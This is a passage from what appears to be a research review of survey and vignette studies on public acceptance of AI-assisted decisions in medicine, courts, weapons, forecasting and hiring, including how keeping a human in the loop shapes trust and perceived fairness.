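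Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal. In their view, people count being an AI against a provider, but a large enough advantage in performance can outweigh it.

The two sides mostly agree about the data but disagree about how to summarize it. The summary matters because other researchers repeat it. For instance, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe Longoni and colleagues as finding that most people preferred a human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. That description is hard to reconcile with the reanalysis.

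Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, also varied whether the AI had proven more accurate than human doctors. They collected 2,675 responses from Americans who imagined having either leukaemia or sleep apnoea, and they recruited extra respondents from minority groups. According to Kirchberger, a German dermatologist, respondents split almost evenly between choosing a human specialist and choosing an AI clinic. Bracic and colleagues report that people were substantially more likely to choose the AI if they learned it was accurate or if their own doctor nudged them towards it.

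This last result suggests that a human can also play a role by recommending the AI, without taking part in the diagnosis. A patient who uses an AI clinic on her family doctor's advice is relying on the doctor's judgement about the AI, but she has no human in the loop if nobody checks the clinic's diagnosis.

Many patients seem to want AI to make diagnosis more accurate and a doctor to stay involved. Karger held seven focus groups with 34 German patients in 2022 and 2023, and asked them to imagine a brain scan for suspected multiple sclerosis. The patients insisted that diagnosis be more accurate with AI than without it, and one wanted an improvement of much more than a few percent. Another wondered why people demand 98% or 99% accuracy from technology when doctors make so many mistakes. The patients still wanted AI only to support the doctor. The group was well educated and fond of technology,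 so other patients could well be more demanding.

### When a doctor starts using AI

Chen and Cui left AI alone out of their comparison. In June 2024 they asked 1,762 Americans to imagine having moderate symptoms and thinking of seeing "Doctor M", who has average experience and expertise. Each participant read one of four descriptions of the doctor, then chose one of five answers to rate how likely they were to seek the doctor's help. The researchers converted these answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

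| What participants read | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| The doctor doesn't use AI at all | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
| The doctor uses AI to a moderate extent | 0.34 |
| The doctor uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

The doctor remained fully in charge in every version, but people still avoided the one who used AI. Mentioning any AI use accounted for most of this effect, and going from moderate to extensive use added only another 0.04.

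The size of the penalty depends on which doctor serves as the baseline. A doctor who makes moderate use of AI scores 0.16 lower than one who doesn't mention AI, and 0.29 lower than one who rules it out. In their main analysis, Chen and Cui compare the two groups without AI use, combined, with the two groups with it, and the difference is about 0.25, or one full step on the five-point scale. With only the doctor who doesn't mention AI as the baseline, it would be about 0.18.

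The right baseline is unclear. Participants who read nothing about AI may have assumed that a modern doctor uses some, in which case only the doctor described as avoiding AI represents a doctor working alone. But saying that Doctor M avoids AI may also have made Doctor M more appealing, by suggesting that this doctor takes time to think about each patient and that a good doctor might want to avoid AI. Chen and Cui didn't ask participants what they assumed, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

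The kind of AI may matter even more. All three descriptions that mentioned AI used ChatGPT as the example. A patient could reasonably worry about a doctor who types symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot and still be glad that a radiologist uses approved software to look for tumours. Chen and Cui suggest this difference as a reason their results are so much more negative than earlier ones. General-purpose models have also improved a lot since June 2024, though patients' opinions of them may not have improved as much.

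Other evidence suggests that people view specific tools more favorably than AI in general. Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (2026) reports on two American surveys in which only 17% trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. When the same researchers described a tool that helps clinicians spot cervical cancer in images, people rated five reactions to it, with its potential rated highest and their fear of it lowest. The surveys were probably done some time before the results were presented in December 2025, because only 21% of respondents had used ChatGPT.

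Chen and Cui had predicted that the aversion in their experiment would be stronger among Republicans, but Republicans and Democrats reacted alike, as did people of different ages, genders and education levels. People who often used AI penalised the doctor less. People who said they knew a lot about AI seemed to penalise the doctor more, but this result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). Knowledge and use also tend to go together, which makes their separate effects difficult to estimate.

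In a mediation analysis, lower trust in the doctor as a professional accounted for about two thirds of the drop in people's intention to seek help. Participants apparently took the use of AI as a sign that the doctor was less skilled, though the researchers only measured trust and didn't vary it.

### Other evidence that AI can cost a doctor trust

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) got a similar result with medical advice that they labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. People judged the advice less favourably when the label combined a human with AI than when it named only a human, according to a review by Schaffernak and colleagues. So a human's involvement didn't remove the penalty. In 2025 Reis and colleagues studied how people see physicians who use AI, and again AI lowered the ratings. They advised doctors to explain why they use AI and how it benefits the patient, according to Patient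 Care Online (2025).

People express the same preference when asked directly. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 Americans in November 2025 which way of reaching a complex diagnosis they would trust most. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, 26.7% chose a doctor who diagnoses first and then uses AI to confirm the diagnosis, and 7.8% chose an AI that diagnoses first and a doctor who then reviews the diagnosis.

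In the Quinnipiac poll a few months later, by contrast, most Americans wanted a human and AI to read medical scans together. The main reason is probably that Quinnipiac told people to assume the AI was more accurate, while Kirchberger didn't mention accuracy. Reading a scan is also a narrower task than making a complex diagnosis, and people may find it easier to believe that software is good at it.

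Quinnipiac's sample is also better. Kirchberger's respondents came from an online panel, and 65% were men. He also asked them how their doctor had reacted when they brought up health information from AI, and 91% picked a specific reaction. It seems unlikely that so many had had that conversation. Some respondents evidently answered without much thought, though this wouldn't by itself produce a majority for the doctor alone.

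Schaffernak and colleagues list two experiments that found no penalty, one by Zondag and colleagues (2024) and one by Longoni and colleagues. In both, people rated a doctor with AI about as highly as a doctor alone. Publication dates can't explain why results differ across experiments, since Zondag and colleagues and Reis and colleagues both published in 2024. The experiments also differ in what the AI did for the doctor, and most tested only one role for it.

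### Highlighting an image or suggesting a diagnosis

Schaffernak and colleagues varied the doctor's use of AI in two vignette experiments in Germany in 2025. Participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a check of the retina for signs of future illness, and a follow-up for glaucoma. Each participant read about the same type of doctor in all four visits. The doctor worked without AI, with descriptive AI, or with diagnostic AI. Descriptive AI highlights features in the images and leaves their interpretation to the doctor, while diagnostic AI also suggests a preliminary diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

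In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive AI and 5.00 with diagnostic AI. Only the score for diagnostic AI differed significantly from the others. Participants also considered the doctor who used diagnostic AI less trustworthy.

They were also somewhat more concerned about uniqueness neglect, agreeing more with statements such as "This medical provider would not take my unique circumstances into account." The average rose from 2.96 to 3.24 on a seven-point scale, so most still leaned towards disagreeing. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers included people who had failed a question about what the AI did, so it is weaker evidence than the result on trust.

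Many participants wrote that they feared the doctor would rely too much on the AI, and some suggested that the doctor should reach a diagnosis before looking at the AI's suggestion. The researchers tested this order in the second experiment, with 570 people. In half of the versions with AI, the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, and in the other half, the doctor assessed the images alone before seeing the output.

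| How the doctor worked | Trust in the decisions (1 to 7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| With descriptive AI from the start | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| With descriptive AI after an independent assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| With diagnostic AI from the start | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| With diagnostic AI after an independent assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Diagnostic AI lowered trust only when the doctor used it from the start. When the doctor judged the case first, people trusted the decision about as much as they did with descriptive AI or no AI.

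Descriptive AI raised trust above the level for a doctor without AI. Schaffernak and colleagues hadn't expected this, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in the first experiment, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, people may trust a doctor with AI more or less than a doctor without it, depending on how the doctor uses it.

Other studies also suggest that people prefer doctors to make their own judgment before consulting AI. Kirchberger's respondents were more than three times as likely to choose a doctor who diagnoses before consulting AI as one who reviews the AI's diagnosis. Karger's focus groups also asked for an independent diagnosis by the doctor. In a mock malpractice case by Bernstein and colleagues (2026), cited by Schaffernak and colleagues, laypeople were harsher on a physician who had rejected correct AI advice if the physician had read the scan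 only once, after seeing the advice, than if the physician had first read it without AI.

In the eye experiments, however, the doctor also told the patient their own assessment before consulting the AI. One participant wrote that the AI was reassuring only because the doctor had already stated a diagnosis. A doctor who reaches a conclusion before opening the software but doesn't share it may gain no trust by doing so, because the patient can't tell.

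The stories also left out whether the AI agreed with the doctor. A patient whose doctor diagnoses glaucoma and who then learns that the AI disagrees may feel worse than one who gets a single answer.

Having the doctor judge first also loses much of the time that AI could save. The same is true of having an official do a full analysis, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants preferred.

The penalties in Germany were much smaller than those in Chen and Cui's study. Using diagnostic AI from the start lowered trust in the German doctor by 0.30 points, or 5% of the scale. In Chen and Cui's study, moderate AI use lowered Doctor M's rating by 16% of the scale, even compared with saying nothing about AI. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but several differences would tend to make the German penalties smaller. The German participants read about a specialist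 who used a tool designed for examining retinal images, with no mention of ChatGPT. They were also about 25 years old on average, around 70% were women, and most combined a job with part-time study. Few people of that age have glaucoma, and older patients might react differently.

### Less trust in the advice, but similar willingness to follow it

Less trust in a medical decision didn't necessarily make people reject it. In the first German experiment, willingness to follow the advice was 5.55 without AI, 5.62 with descriptive AI and 5.42 with diagnostic AI, with no significant differences. In the second, people were less willing to follow a doctor who used diagnostic AI from the start than one who used descriptive AI, but no use of AI made them significantly less willing than they were with a doctor who used none.

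The stories may be partly responsible. Every visit ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act, and a patient who only half believes that her retina is detaching will probably still agree to treatment. According to Schaffernak and colleagues, Detjen and colleagues (2025) found a similar reaction to mammograms. People trusted an AI's reading less than a doctor's but would still have the biopsy it recommended. Distrust might do more harm when the advice is to do nothing, since a patient who doubts an all-clear may keep looking for another opinion. The researchers also measured willingness with only one question, and the answers were bunched near the top of the scale, which makes differences harder to detect.

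Chen and Cui asked about an earlier choice, whether to see the doctor at all. A patient gives up little by avoiding an unknown Doctor M when there are other doctors nearby, but risks much more by ignoring a specialist who has just found something wrong. Using AI may therefore lose a doctor some patients before the first appointment but have little effect on what patients do after it. No experiment described here followed the same people through both choices, and all the answers were hypothetical.

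### Whether to tell the patient

All of these reactions depend on patients knowing that the doctor uses AI, which they often don't. Bracic and colleagues note that patients also rarely learn how well a system performs or who has approved it. Chen and Cui's figures suggest that doctors have an incentive to hide their use of AI. A doctor who uses AI moderately and says so gets a rating of 0.34, while one who uses it and says nothing presumably gets 0.50. A doctor could get a still higher rating by falsely claiming not to use it.

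Participants in Karger's focus groups, however, would accept AI only if they were told about its use, and some wanted the right to refuse it. A patient who finds out later that AI was used may also lose all trust in the doctor, a risk that a single vignette can't measure.

The German results suggest that doctors could disclose their use of AI with much less loss of trust if they explained how they use it. A patient who hears only "I use AI" learns almost nothing about who made the diagnosis, and may imagine the doctor copying an answer from a screen. A doctor who can truthfully say "I looked at your scan first, and then I checked it with the software" gives the patient the detail that restored trust in the eye experiments. Nobody has yet tested that sentence on people choosing a doctor like Doctor M.

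## Courts and weapons: decisions to punish and to kill

A patient who distrusts her doctor's software may change her mind if she learns that it makes fewer mistakes. Other people have a moral objection to a machine making certain decisions at all, however well it performs. They may feel that whoever sends someone to prison or fires a missile should be capable of pity or have to live with the result. Putting a human in the loop won't necessarily satisfy them if the machine still does most of the deciding.

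In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Bigman and Gray tested for this objection in a series of vignette experiments. In most of them, about 240 Americans and Canadians from MTurk read a story in which a human or a machine made a decision about someone's life or liberty. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for that decision-maker to decide.

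| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |

These gaps range from 0.6 to 1.6 standard deviations. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment on public agencies, the largest difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

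The wording of some stories favored the human over the machine. The parole board consisted of legal and mental health experts and members of the community, while the alternative was a supercomputer that government agencies used for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". Participants also read that the emotional testimony of victims mattered. In the drone story, the machine was described as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When Bigman and Gray removed that phrase and the matching praise for the human officer, the gap fell only from 1.28 to 1.12.

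### When the machine only advises

Bigman and Gray tested a human decider with machine advice in only one experiment, which used a story about surgery. In the story, a boy hit by a car will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. One hundred people chose who should decide whether to operate. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with a recommendation from the computer.

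Of the 100 participants, 96 wanted a human to make the decision, and 64 of them were happy for a machine to help. The other 32 wanted the doctor alone, which Bigman and Gray take as a sign of how hard the aversion is to overcome. Some of them may have had a more practical reason, such as thinking that a surgeon in an emergency has no time to consult a computer. With only 100 participants, the 32% could be off by about nine points in either direction.

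Participants in this experiment chose among three options, whereas those in the others gave ratings, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap in permissibility a human decider closes. Bigman and Gray also did not test the advisory role for parole, driving or drone strikes, and people who would let a computer advise a surgeon may not want one advising an officer on whom to bomb.

### How much of the objection is about performance?

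Bigman and Gray argue that people object even when they know how the decision turned out, because the gap for surgery persisted when the child recovered. But one success doesn't show that a machine is reliable. The child had a 95% chance of surviving the operation whoever ordered it, so a participant could easily have thought that the computer's decision turned out well by luck.

Their experiment with success rates is a better test. When the doctor's and the computer's decisions both turned out well 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer.

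When the success rates were equal, nearly everyone preferred the doctor, so their preference wasn't based only on the stated performance. But most people chose the computer when its success rate was 20 percentage points higher, which suggests they didn't think it simply wrong for a machine to make such a decision. The other 28% still chose the doctor. Some of them presumably didn't believe the figures, so the share with an unconditional moral objection is probably lower. Participants couldn't choose a doctor advised by the computer, an option that might have attracted many people from both groups.

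The computer's advantage also had to be obvious. In a separate experiment, each participant read about either the doctor or the computer, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and everyone was told that the average doctor's rate was 75%. The higher rate made no significant difference to the ratings. A computer with a 95% success rate scored slightly lower than an average doctor (2.63 against 2.94), though this difference wasn't quite statistically significant. A hospital may therefore persuade few people if it publishes its software's success rate without the doctors' rate next to it.

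Making the computer seem more human didn't increase acceptance either. Participants who heard it speak in an expressive voice and describe its emotions credited it with more feeling, but they considered it no more permissible for the computer to decide. Bigman and Gray suspect that a computer claiming to have feelings is unsettling, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

### Human and AI judges

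*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found a smaller penalty for machines. Its first experiment had 1,710 American participants, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three stories about John, who wanted a $2,500 refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John lost in every version, but the versions varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or impossible to follow. In the AI hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.

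On a seven-point scale, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm decided. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, gives more precise results:

- an algorithm instead of a human judge lowered perceived procedural fairness by 0.58 points
- a hearing raised it by 0.29
- reasoning that anyone could follow raised it by 0.30

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an AI judge that holds a hearing and gives understandable reasons and a human judge who does neither. They call this algorithmic offsetting, because the two improvements together roughly make up for the lack of a human judge. They suggest that courts could afford both because hearings before a computer may be cheap.

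The comparison is unfair to human judges, though, because they can hold hearings too. A hearing helped the human judge at least as much as it helped the algorithm. The gap between them was about 0.65 points when both held a hearing and 0.52 when neither did, a difference that could be due to chance. Algorithmic offsetting therefore makes sense where the realistic alternative is a hurried human decision on paper, but it gives defendants who already get a proper hearing no reason to prefer the AI.

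Around a fifth of participants also couldn't correctly recall whether John had a hearing, so the effect of a hearing on people who notice it is probably larger than 0.29.

Chen and colleagues told participants that the human and the algorithm both predicted very accurately whether defendants would flee or reoffend, but participants still expected the algorithm to be less accurate. In a mediation analysis, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic judges, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood the defendant's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether the defendant had a voice for only 2%. The remaining 30% or so could include a moral objection to machine judges and anything else the researchers didn't measure.

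This seems to suggest that doubt about performance matters more than moral objection, although Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that expected accuracy did not significantly explain the penalty for AI alone. People who dislike robot judges for moral reasons may well also rate them as less accurate.

The penalty here was about 10% of the scale, compared with 40% for parole in Bigman and Gray's experiment. The difference may come from the questions asked. Chen and colleagues asked whether the procedure was fair, while Bigman and Gray asked whether the machine should be making the decision, which is closer to legitimacy.

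### A judge who follows the computer

The AI judges in that experiment decided without a human. Simmons, in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System* (2018), tested the more common arrangement, in which a program advises a human judge. About 600 MTurk participants read about a man arrested for armed robbery. Half read that a judge with over ten years' experience of bail hearings set bail alone, and half read that the judge accepted the recommendation of software described as highly accurate at predicting who will appear in court. Bail was either $4,000 or $20,000.

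The software made little difference to how fair people thought the process was. When bail was $4,000, 84% said the process had treated the defendant very or somewhat fairly if the judge acted alone, and 80% said so if the judge followed the program. When bail was $20,000, the figures were 81% and 83%. In the $4,000 case, the share who answered "very fairly" was 59% without the software and 50% with it, but each group had fewer than 150 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues cite Simmons as finding that people are sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms, but these answers show little sign of that.

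The two studies suggest that involving a human judge prevents most of the loss of public acceptance caused by using an algorithm. The evidence is indirect because Simmons had no group in which the software decided alone, so his experiment can't show that the judge increased acceptance. He also asked whether the process was fair to the defendant, and $4,000 bail for armed robbery is not obviously harsh, whoever set the amount.

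The judge in this story visibly did nothing but agree with the program. Simmons deliberately left it vague how often the judge follows the program, so the story could describe either careful review or nominal oversight. Elsewhere in the article, he warns that if a judge routinely follows the computer, it could look as though the human has left the loop. Respondents saw only one case, so they could not have noticed such a routine, and neither could a defendant who appears before a judge once.

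### Which part of the judge's work

Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, split a court decision into four stages and asked 269 Lithuanians how much automation at each stage would produce the fairest verdict. More than half had been to court, as witnesses, litigants or in some other role, and a fifth worked in law.

| Stage | Judge alone | Low automation | Intermediate | High | Full |
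|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 9.7% | 20.1% | 39.4% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| Analysing it | 14.1% | 48.7% | 19.3% | 16.0% | 1.1% |
| Choosing the decision | 15.6% | 48.7% | 21.2% | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| Writing the judgment | 17.8% | 45.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 2.2% |

Hardly anyone wanted to remove the judge from any stage, but few wanted the judge to work without software. For gathering information, the most popular choice was a program that searches for material and highlights what is most relevant, leaving the judge to select from it. For the other three stages, most people preferred less automation. Barysė and Sarel found no significant differences among those three, so people don't seem to want less automation for choosing a verdict than for the other two.

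Even under "low automation" at the writing stage, the program drafts the judgment with its reasons, and the judge can accept the draft, edit it or write another. Another third of respondents chose more automation than this, such as giving the judge only a limited time to reject the program's text, or letting the judge edit it only in exceptional cases. Some of these arrangements would be hard to distinguish from nominal oversight. Lawyers wanted less automation in writing than other people did, perhaps because they know how much can depend on a judgment's wording, or because influencing that wording is part of their job.

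These respondents were probably unusually open to technology. Barysė and Sarel recruited them through a legal news site, Facebook groups and personal contacts, and the respondents' average trust in legal technology was 4.7 out of 7. Barysė and Sarel also didn't tell them what kind of case the court was deciding or how accurate the program was, so someone who pictured a dispute over a fence might answer differently about a murder trial.

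### Objections that a judge can't remove

Simmons describes two objections that have little to do with the machine's error rate. One comes from the legal scholar Stephen Henderson, who proposes that the final decider in criminal justice should always be human because this seems "important to our humanity". He concedes that decisions with human influence are often less accurate. A human decider meets Henderson's objection by definition, as long as the person really makes the decision.

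The other is an objection to judging individuals by statistics about groups. Milton Fosque had been convicted of drunk driving for the third time in Pennsylvania when reporters told him about a planned risk assessment tool. It would have added points for being a man and living in a city, and put his chance of reoffending at 49%. "They're using statistics to determine what's going to happen to me?" he asked. "That ain't right." He complained that the tool took no account of how long he had been sober.

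A judge who reads 49% on a screen and sentences Fosque accordingly is still relying on those statistics. To answer Fosque's complaint, the judge would have to ask about his sobriety and be willing to depart from the score. So a human in the loop may satisfy people who want a human to be responsible, but leave someone like Fosque still dissatisfied.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

In Bigman and Gray's drone story, a US military drone over Baghdad detects a man hiding in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire, despite the risk to civilians. In one version, the missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school. In another, it kills him and causes only minor injuries to a few bystanders.

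People were more accepting of both decision-makers after the successful strike, but the gap between them didn't change significantly. Across the two outcomes, the colonel's average rating was 3.53 and the computer's was 1.90. Participants knew what had happened to civilians, but not how often the colonel or the computer hits the wrong person, or who would be held responsible for a mistake. Someone who rated the computer low might have objected to a machine killing people, expected it to do worse next time, or worried that nobody would be punished for the children's deaths.

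The human's abilities also mattered. In a related experiment, Bigman and Gray described only Colonel Jones and varied them. Permissibility fell from 3.27 to 2.71 when he was poor at thinking and planning, and from 3.24 to 2.76 when he had little capacity for feeling. Both lower scores are still well above the computer's average, though the comparison is rough because it is across experiments. People seem to want an officer who can understand and feel what he is doing, and a legal requirement for a human signature does not guarantee that.

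Opposition to autonomous weapons also depends on what people stand to gain from them. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz reported two survey experiments with Americans. Respondents were more supportive of developing such weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them when the weapons would protect American soldiers.

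Neither condition makes a machine more compassionate or better at sparing civilians. If people thought it absolutely wrong for a machine to kill, an enemy's weapons programme shouldn't change their minds. For many Americans, other considerations seem able to outweigh the moral objection, much as a higher success rate did for most people in the surgery story. A poll about autonomous weapons in the abstract is therefore a poor guide to what the public would accept during a war.

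### Do higher stakes always make people want a human?

People don't always seem to insist more strongly on a human when the stakes are higher. In the Swiss survey, respondents did accept AI far more readily for detecting fake news than for ending a patient's therapy. But in Bigman and Gray's experiments, the gap for parole was about twice as large as the gap for surgery that could kill a child. Parole boards consider remorse and rehabilitation, and people may think a machine is worse at judging those than at weighing surgical risk. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because these were separate experiments with different wording.

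Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by randomly assigning people to the three stories about John Smith. These are the average fairness ratings from their first experiment, calculated from their regression results.

| What John stands to lose | Human decides | AI decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $2,500 refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| His freedom until trial | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Up to ten extra years in prison | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

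The gap grows with the stakes, but not by a statistically significant amount. Chen and colleagues correctly report no evidence of a stronger preference for humans in the more serious cases, though their experiment was too small to rule one out. The gap for sentencing could plausibly be from 0.25 points smaller than the gap for refunds to 0.65 points larger.

Participants thought it fairer for an AI to give John the maximum prison sentence than for a human to refuse him a refund. They probably felt that he deserved the refund, and that he also deserved the sentence because a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her. Fairness ratings can evidently depend more on what people think of the result than on who decided it.

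For *In AI we trust?* (2020), Theo Araujo and colleagues gave 958 people in the Netherlands scenarios from the media, health and justice in which either an AI or a human expert made a decision. Respondents often rated the AI's decision as highly as the expert's, and in some of the high-impact cases they rated it fairer. But they were largely worried about the risks of automated decisions in general.

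High stakes make a machine's mistakes more frightening, but also a human's prejudice or carelessness. A defendant who expects the judge to be biased against him has more reason to prefer an algorithm when he faces fifteen years in prison than when he faces a fine.

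## Why a human makes AI decisions easier to accept

In most of the studies so far, people were at least somewhat happier with a human involved, though a defendant who expects a prejudiced judge may prefer software. Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant, and she learns that a recruiter read her file before the rejection went out. She might like this because she could have argued with the recruiter, because he might have noticed something her CV leaves out, because reading her file was a courtesy, or because she now knows whom to blame.

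All four reasons could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| If people want a human because a human... | ...then acceptance should rise |
|---|---|
| gives them control | only among people who can change or influence the decision |
| sees the individual case | when the human considers things that are hard to count |
| shows respect by paying attention | even if the attention comes too late to change the result |
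| can take responsibility | whenever a particular person answers for the decision, however little work they did |

### Control

Most of the evidence on control comes from forecasting. Statistical formulas have predicted better than experts since at least the 1950s, and Grove and colleagues' review of 136 studies put the formulas' average advantage at 10%. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined why people stick with human forecasts anyway. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates, using eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

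Before the paid round, one group of participants watched the model forecast 15 students' results and saw its errors. A second group made their own forecasts and saw their own errors, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

Participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, even though it forecast better. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in this task, and nearly twice as large in a later one about airline passengers. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these people chose it less often than people who had never seen it work, though in one study the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing their own, larger errors didn't make participants significantly less willing to rely on their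 own forecasts.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a way to reduce this aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked people to predict school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could use the model's forecasts or their own. The researchers varied how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts.

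| Experiment | Permitted changes | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, even though two is small next to the model's average error of 17.5. Participants who were allowed two percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. They seem to have wanted some control without caring much about the amount. They also earned more than people who couldn't adjust the forecasts, because more of them used the model.

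The effect lasted after people had seen the model's mistakes. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts with an assigned method, learned how large their errors were, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied. Later, 30% of them chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had never been allowed any. But the people who hadn't been allowed adjustments also hadn't made forecasts of their own yet, so they hadn't learned how inaccurate their forecasts would be.

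Some results are hard to explain by a desire for control. In one of the 2015 studies, participants chose between the model and a stranger, so neither option gave them any control, but seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. Most people who hadn't seen the model's mistakes bet on it, willingly giving up control. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) likewise argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. People therefore seem to object to machines that make visible mistakes, and they may like being able to adjust a model's output because it lets them feel they can fix those mistakes.

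Correcting an AI's mistakes can also lower people's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had people review software that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the software less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Correcting a box presumably makes the error harder to forget. Correcting the software had no such effect when the task was to pick the words that best showed a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion.

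People want to adjust forecasts made by other people as well as those made by machines. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that permission to adjust raised the use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and of an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

### Whose control?

All these participants used the advice themselves. They saw each forecast, decided whether to change it and collected the bonus. A job applicant does none of this. When an employer puts a recruiter in the loop who can adjust the AI's decision, the applicant can at most try to persuade the recruiter.

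Newman, Fast and Harmon, in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair* (2020), came closest to testing whether the result carries over. They gave the power to make a small adjustment to a personnel department and asked 189 online participants how fair the process was. A company set its end-of-year bonuses in one of four ways:

- an algorithm set them
- an algorithm set them, and the personnel team could move each figure by up to 10%
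- the personnel team set them, with the option of consulting an algorithm
- the personnel team set them without an algorithm

Participants rated the two algorithm-led processes about half a standard deviation less fair than the two human-led ones. Newman and colleagues conclude that a small adjustment, which is enough to persuade users, does little to make the process seem fairer to the people affected.

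That is plausible but goes a bit beyond the data. Each version had fewer than 50 readers on average, and the researchers report no direct comparison between the algorithm alone and the algorithm with adjustments, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The readers were also onlookers with no bonus at stake. Still, control probably reassures mainly the person who has it. The result fits the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, in which an employee who handled only borderline cases made no detectable difference.

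### Seeing the individual case

Newman and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call reductionism. People think an algorithm reduces a worker to numbers and ignores the context behind those numbers. This resembles patients' worry about uniqueness neglect. In one experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen whom. On average, they rated the decision's fairness 4.92 out of 7 when managers made it and 4.21 when the algorithm did.

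Participants expected both the managers and the algorithm to take account of figures such as hours worked, but they expected the managers to pay more attention to leadership, attitude and potential (5.43 against 4.53). They guessed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 against 6, but thought it missed the important ones.

A larger experiment varied both who made the decisions and what information they used. The researchers told 1,654 employees of a private university about a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay, which was believable because the staff knew that personnel changes were coming. Replacing a human team with an algorithm lowered fairness ratings by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. Basing decisions on figures, such as project completion rates, instead of personal qualities, such as leadership skills, lowered them by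 0.28 points.

So a human who considers only numbers loses much of the advantage, as the individual-case explanation predicts. But the algorithm was also rated lower when the researchers said it considered personal qualities, perhaps because staff didn't believe it could. Both effects are small, and only about one in six employees contacted took part. Those who did rated even the human team below the midpoint of the scale, at 3.52 on average.

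The most realistic of these experiments put people in the position of decision subjects. The researchers told 213 students that they were about to record a five-minute video interview, and that the best performers would go on a list for future job opportunities. Either personnel professionals or an algorithm would score the videos. (The researchers then blamed a technical problem and sent everyone home without recording anything.)

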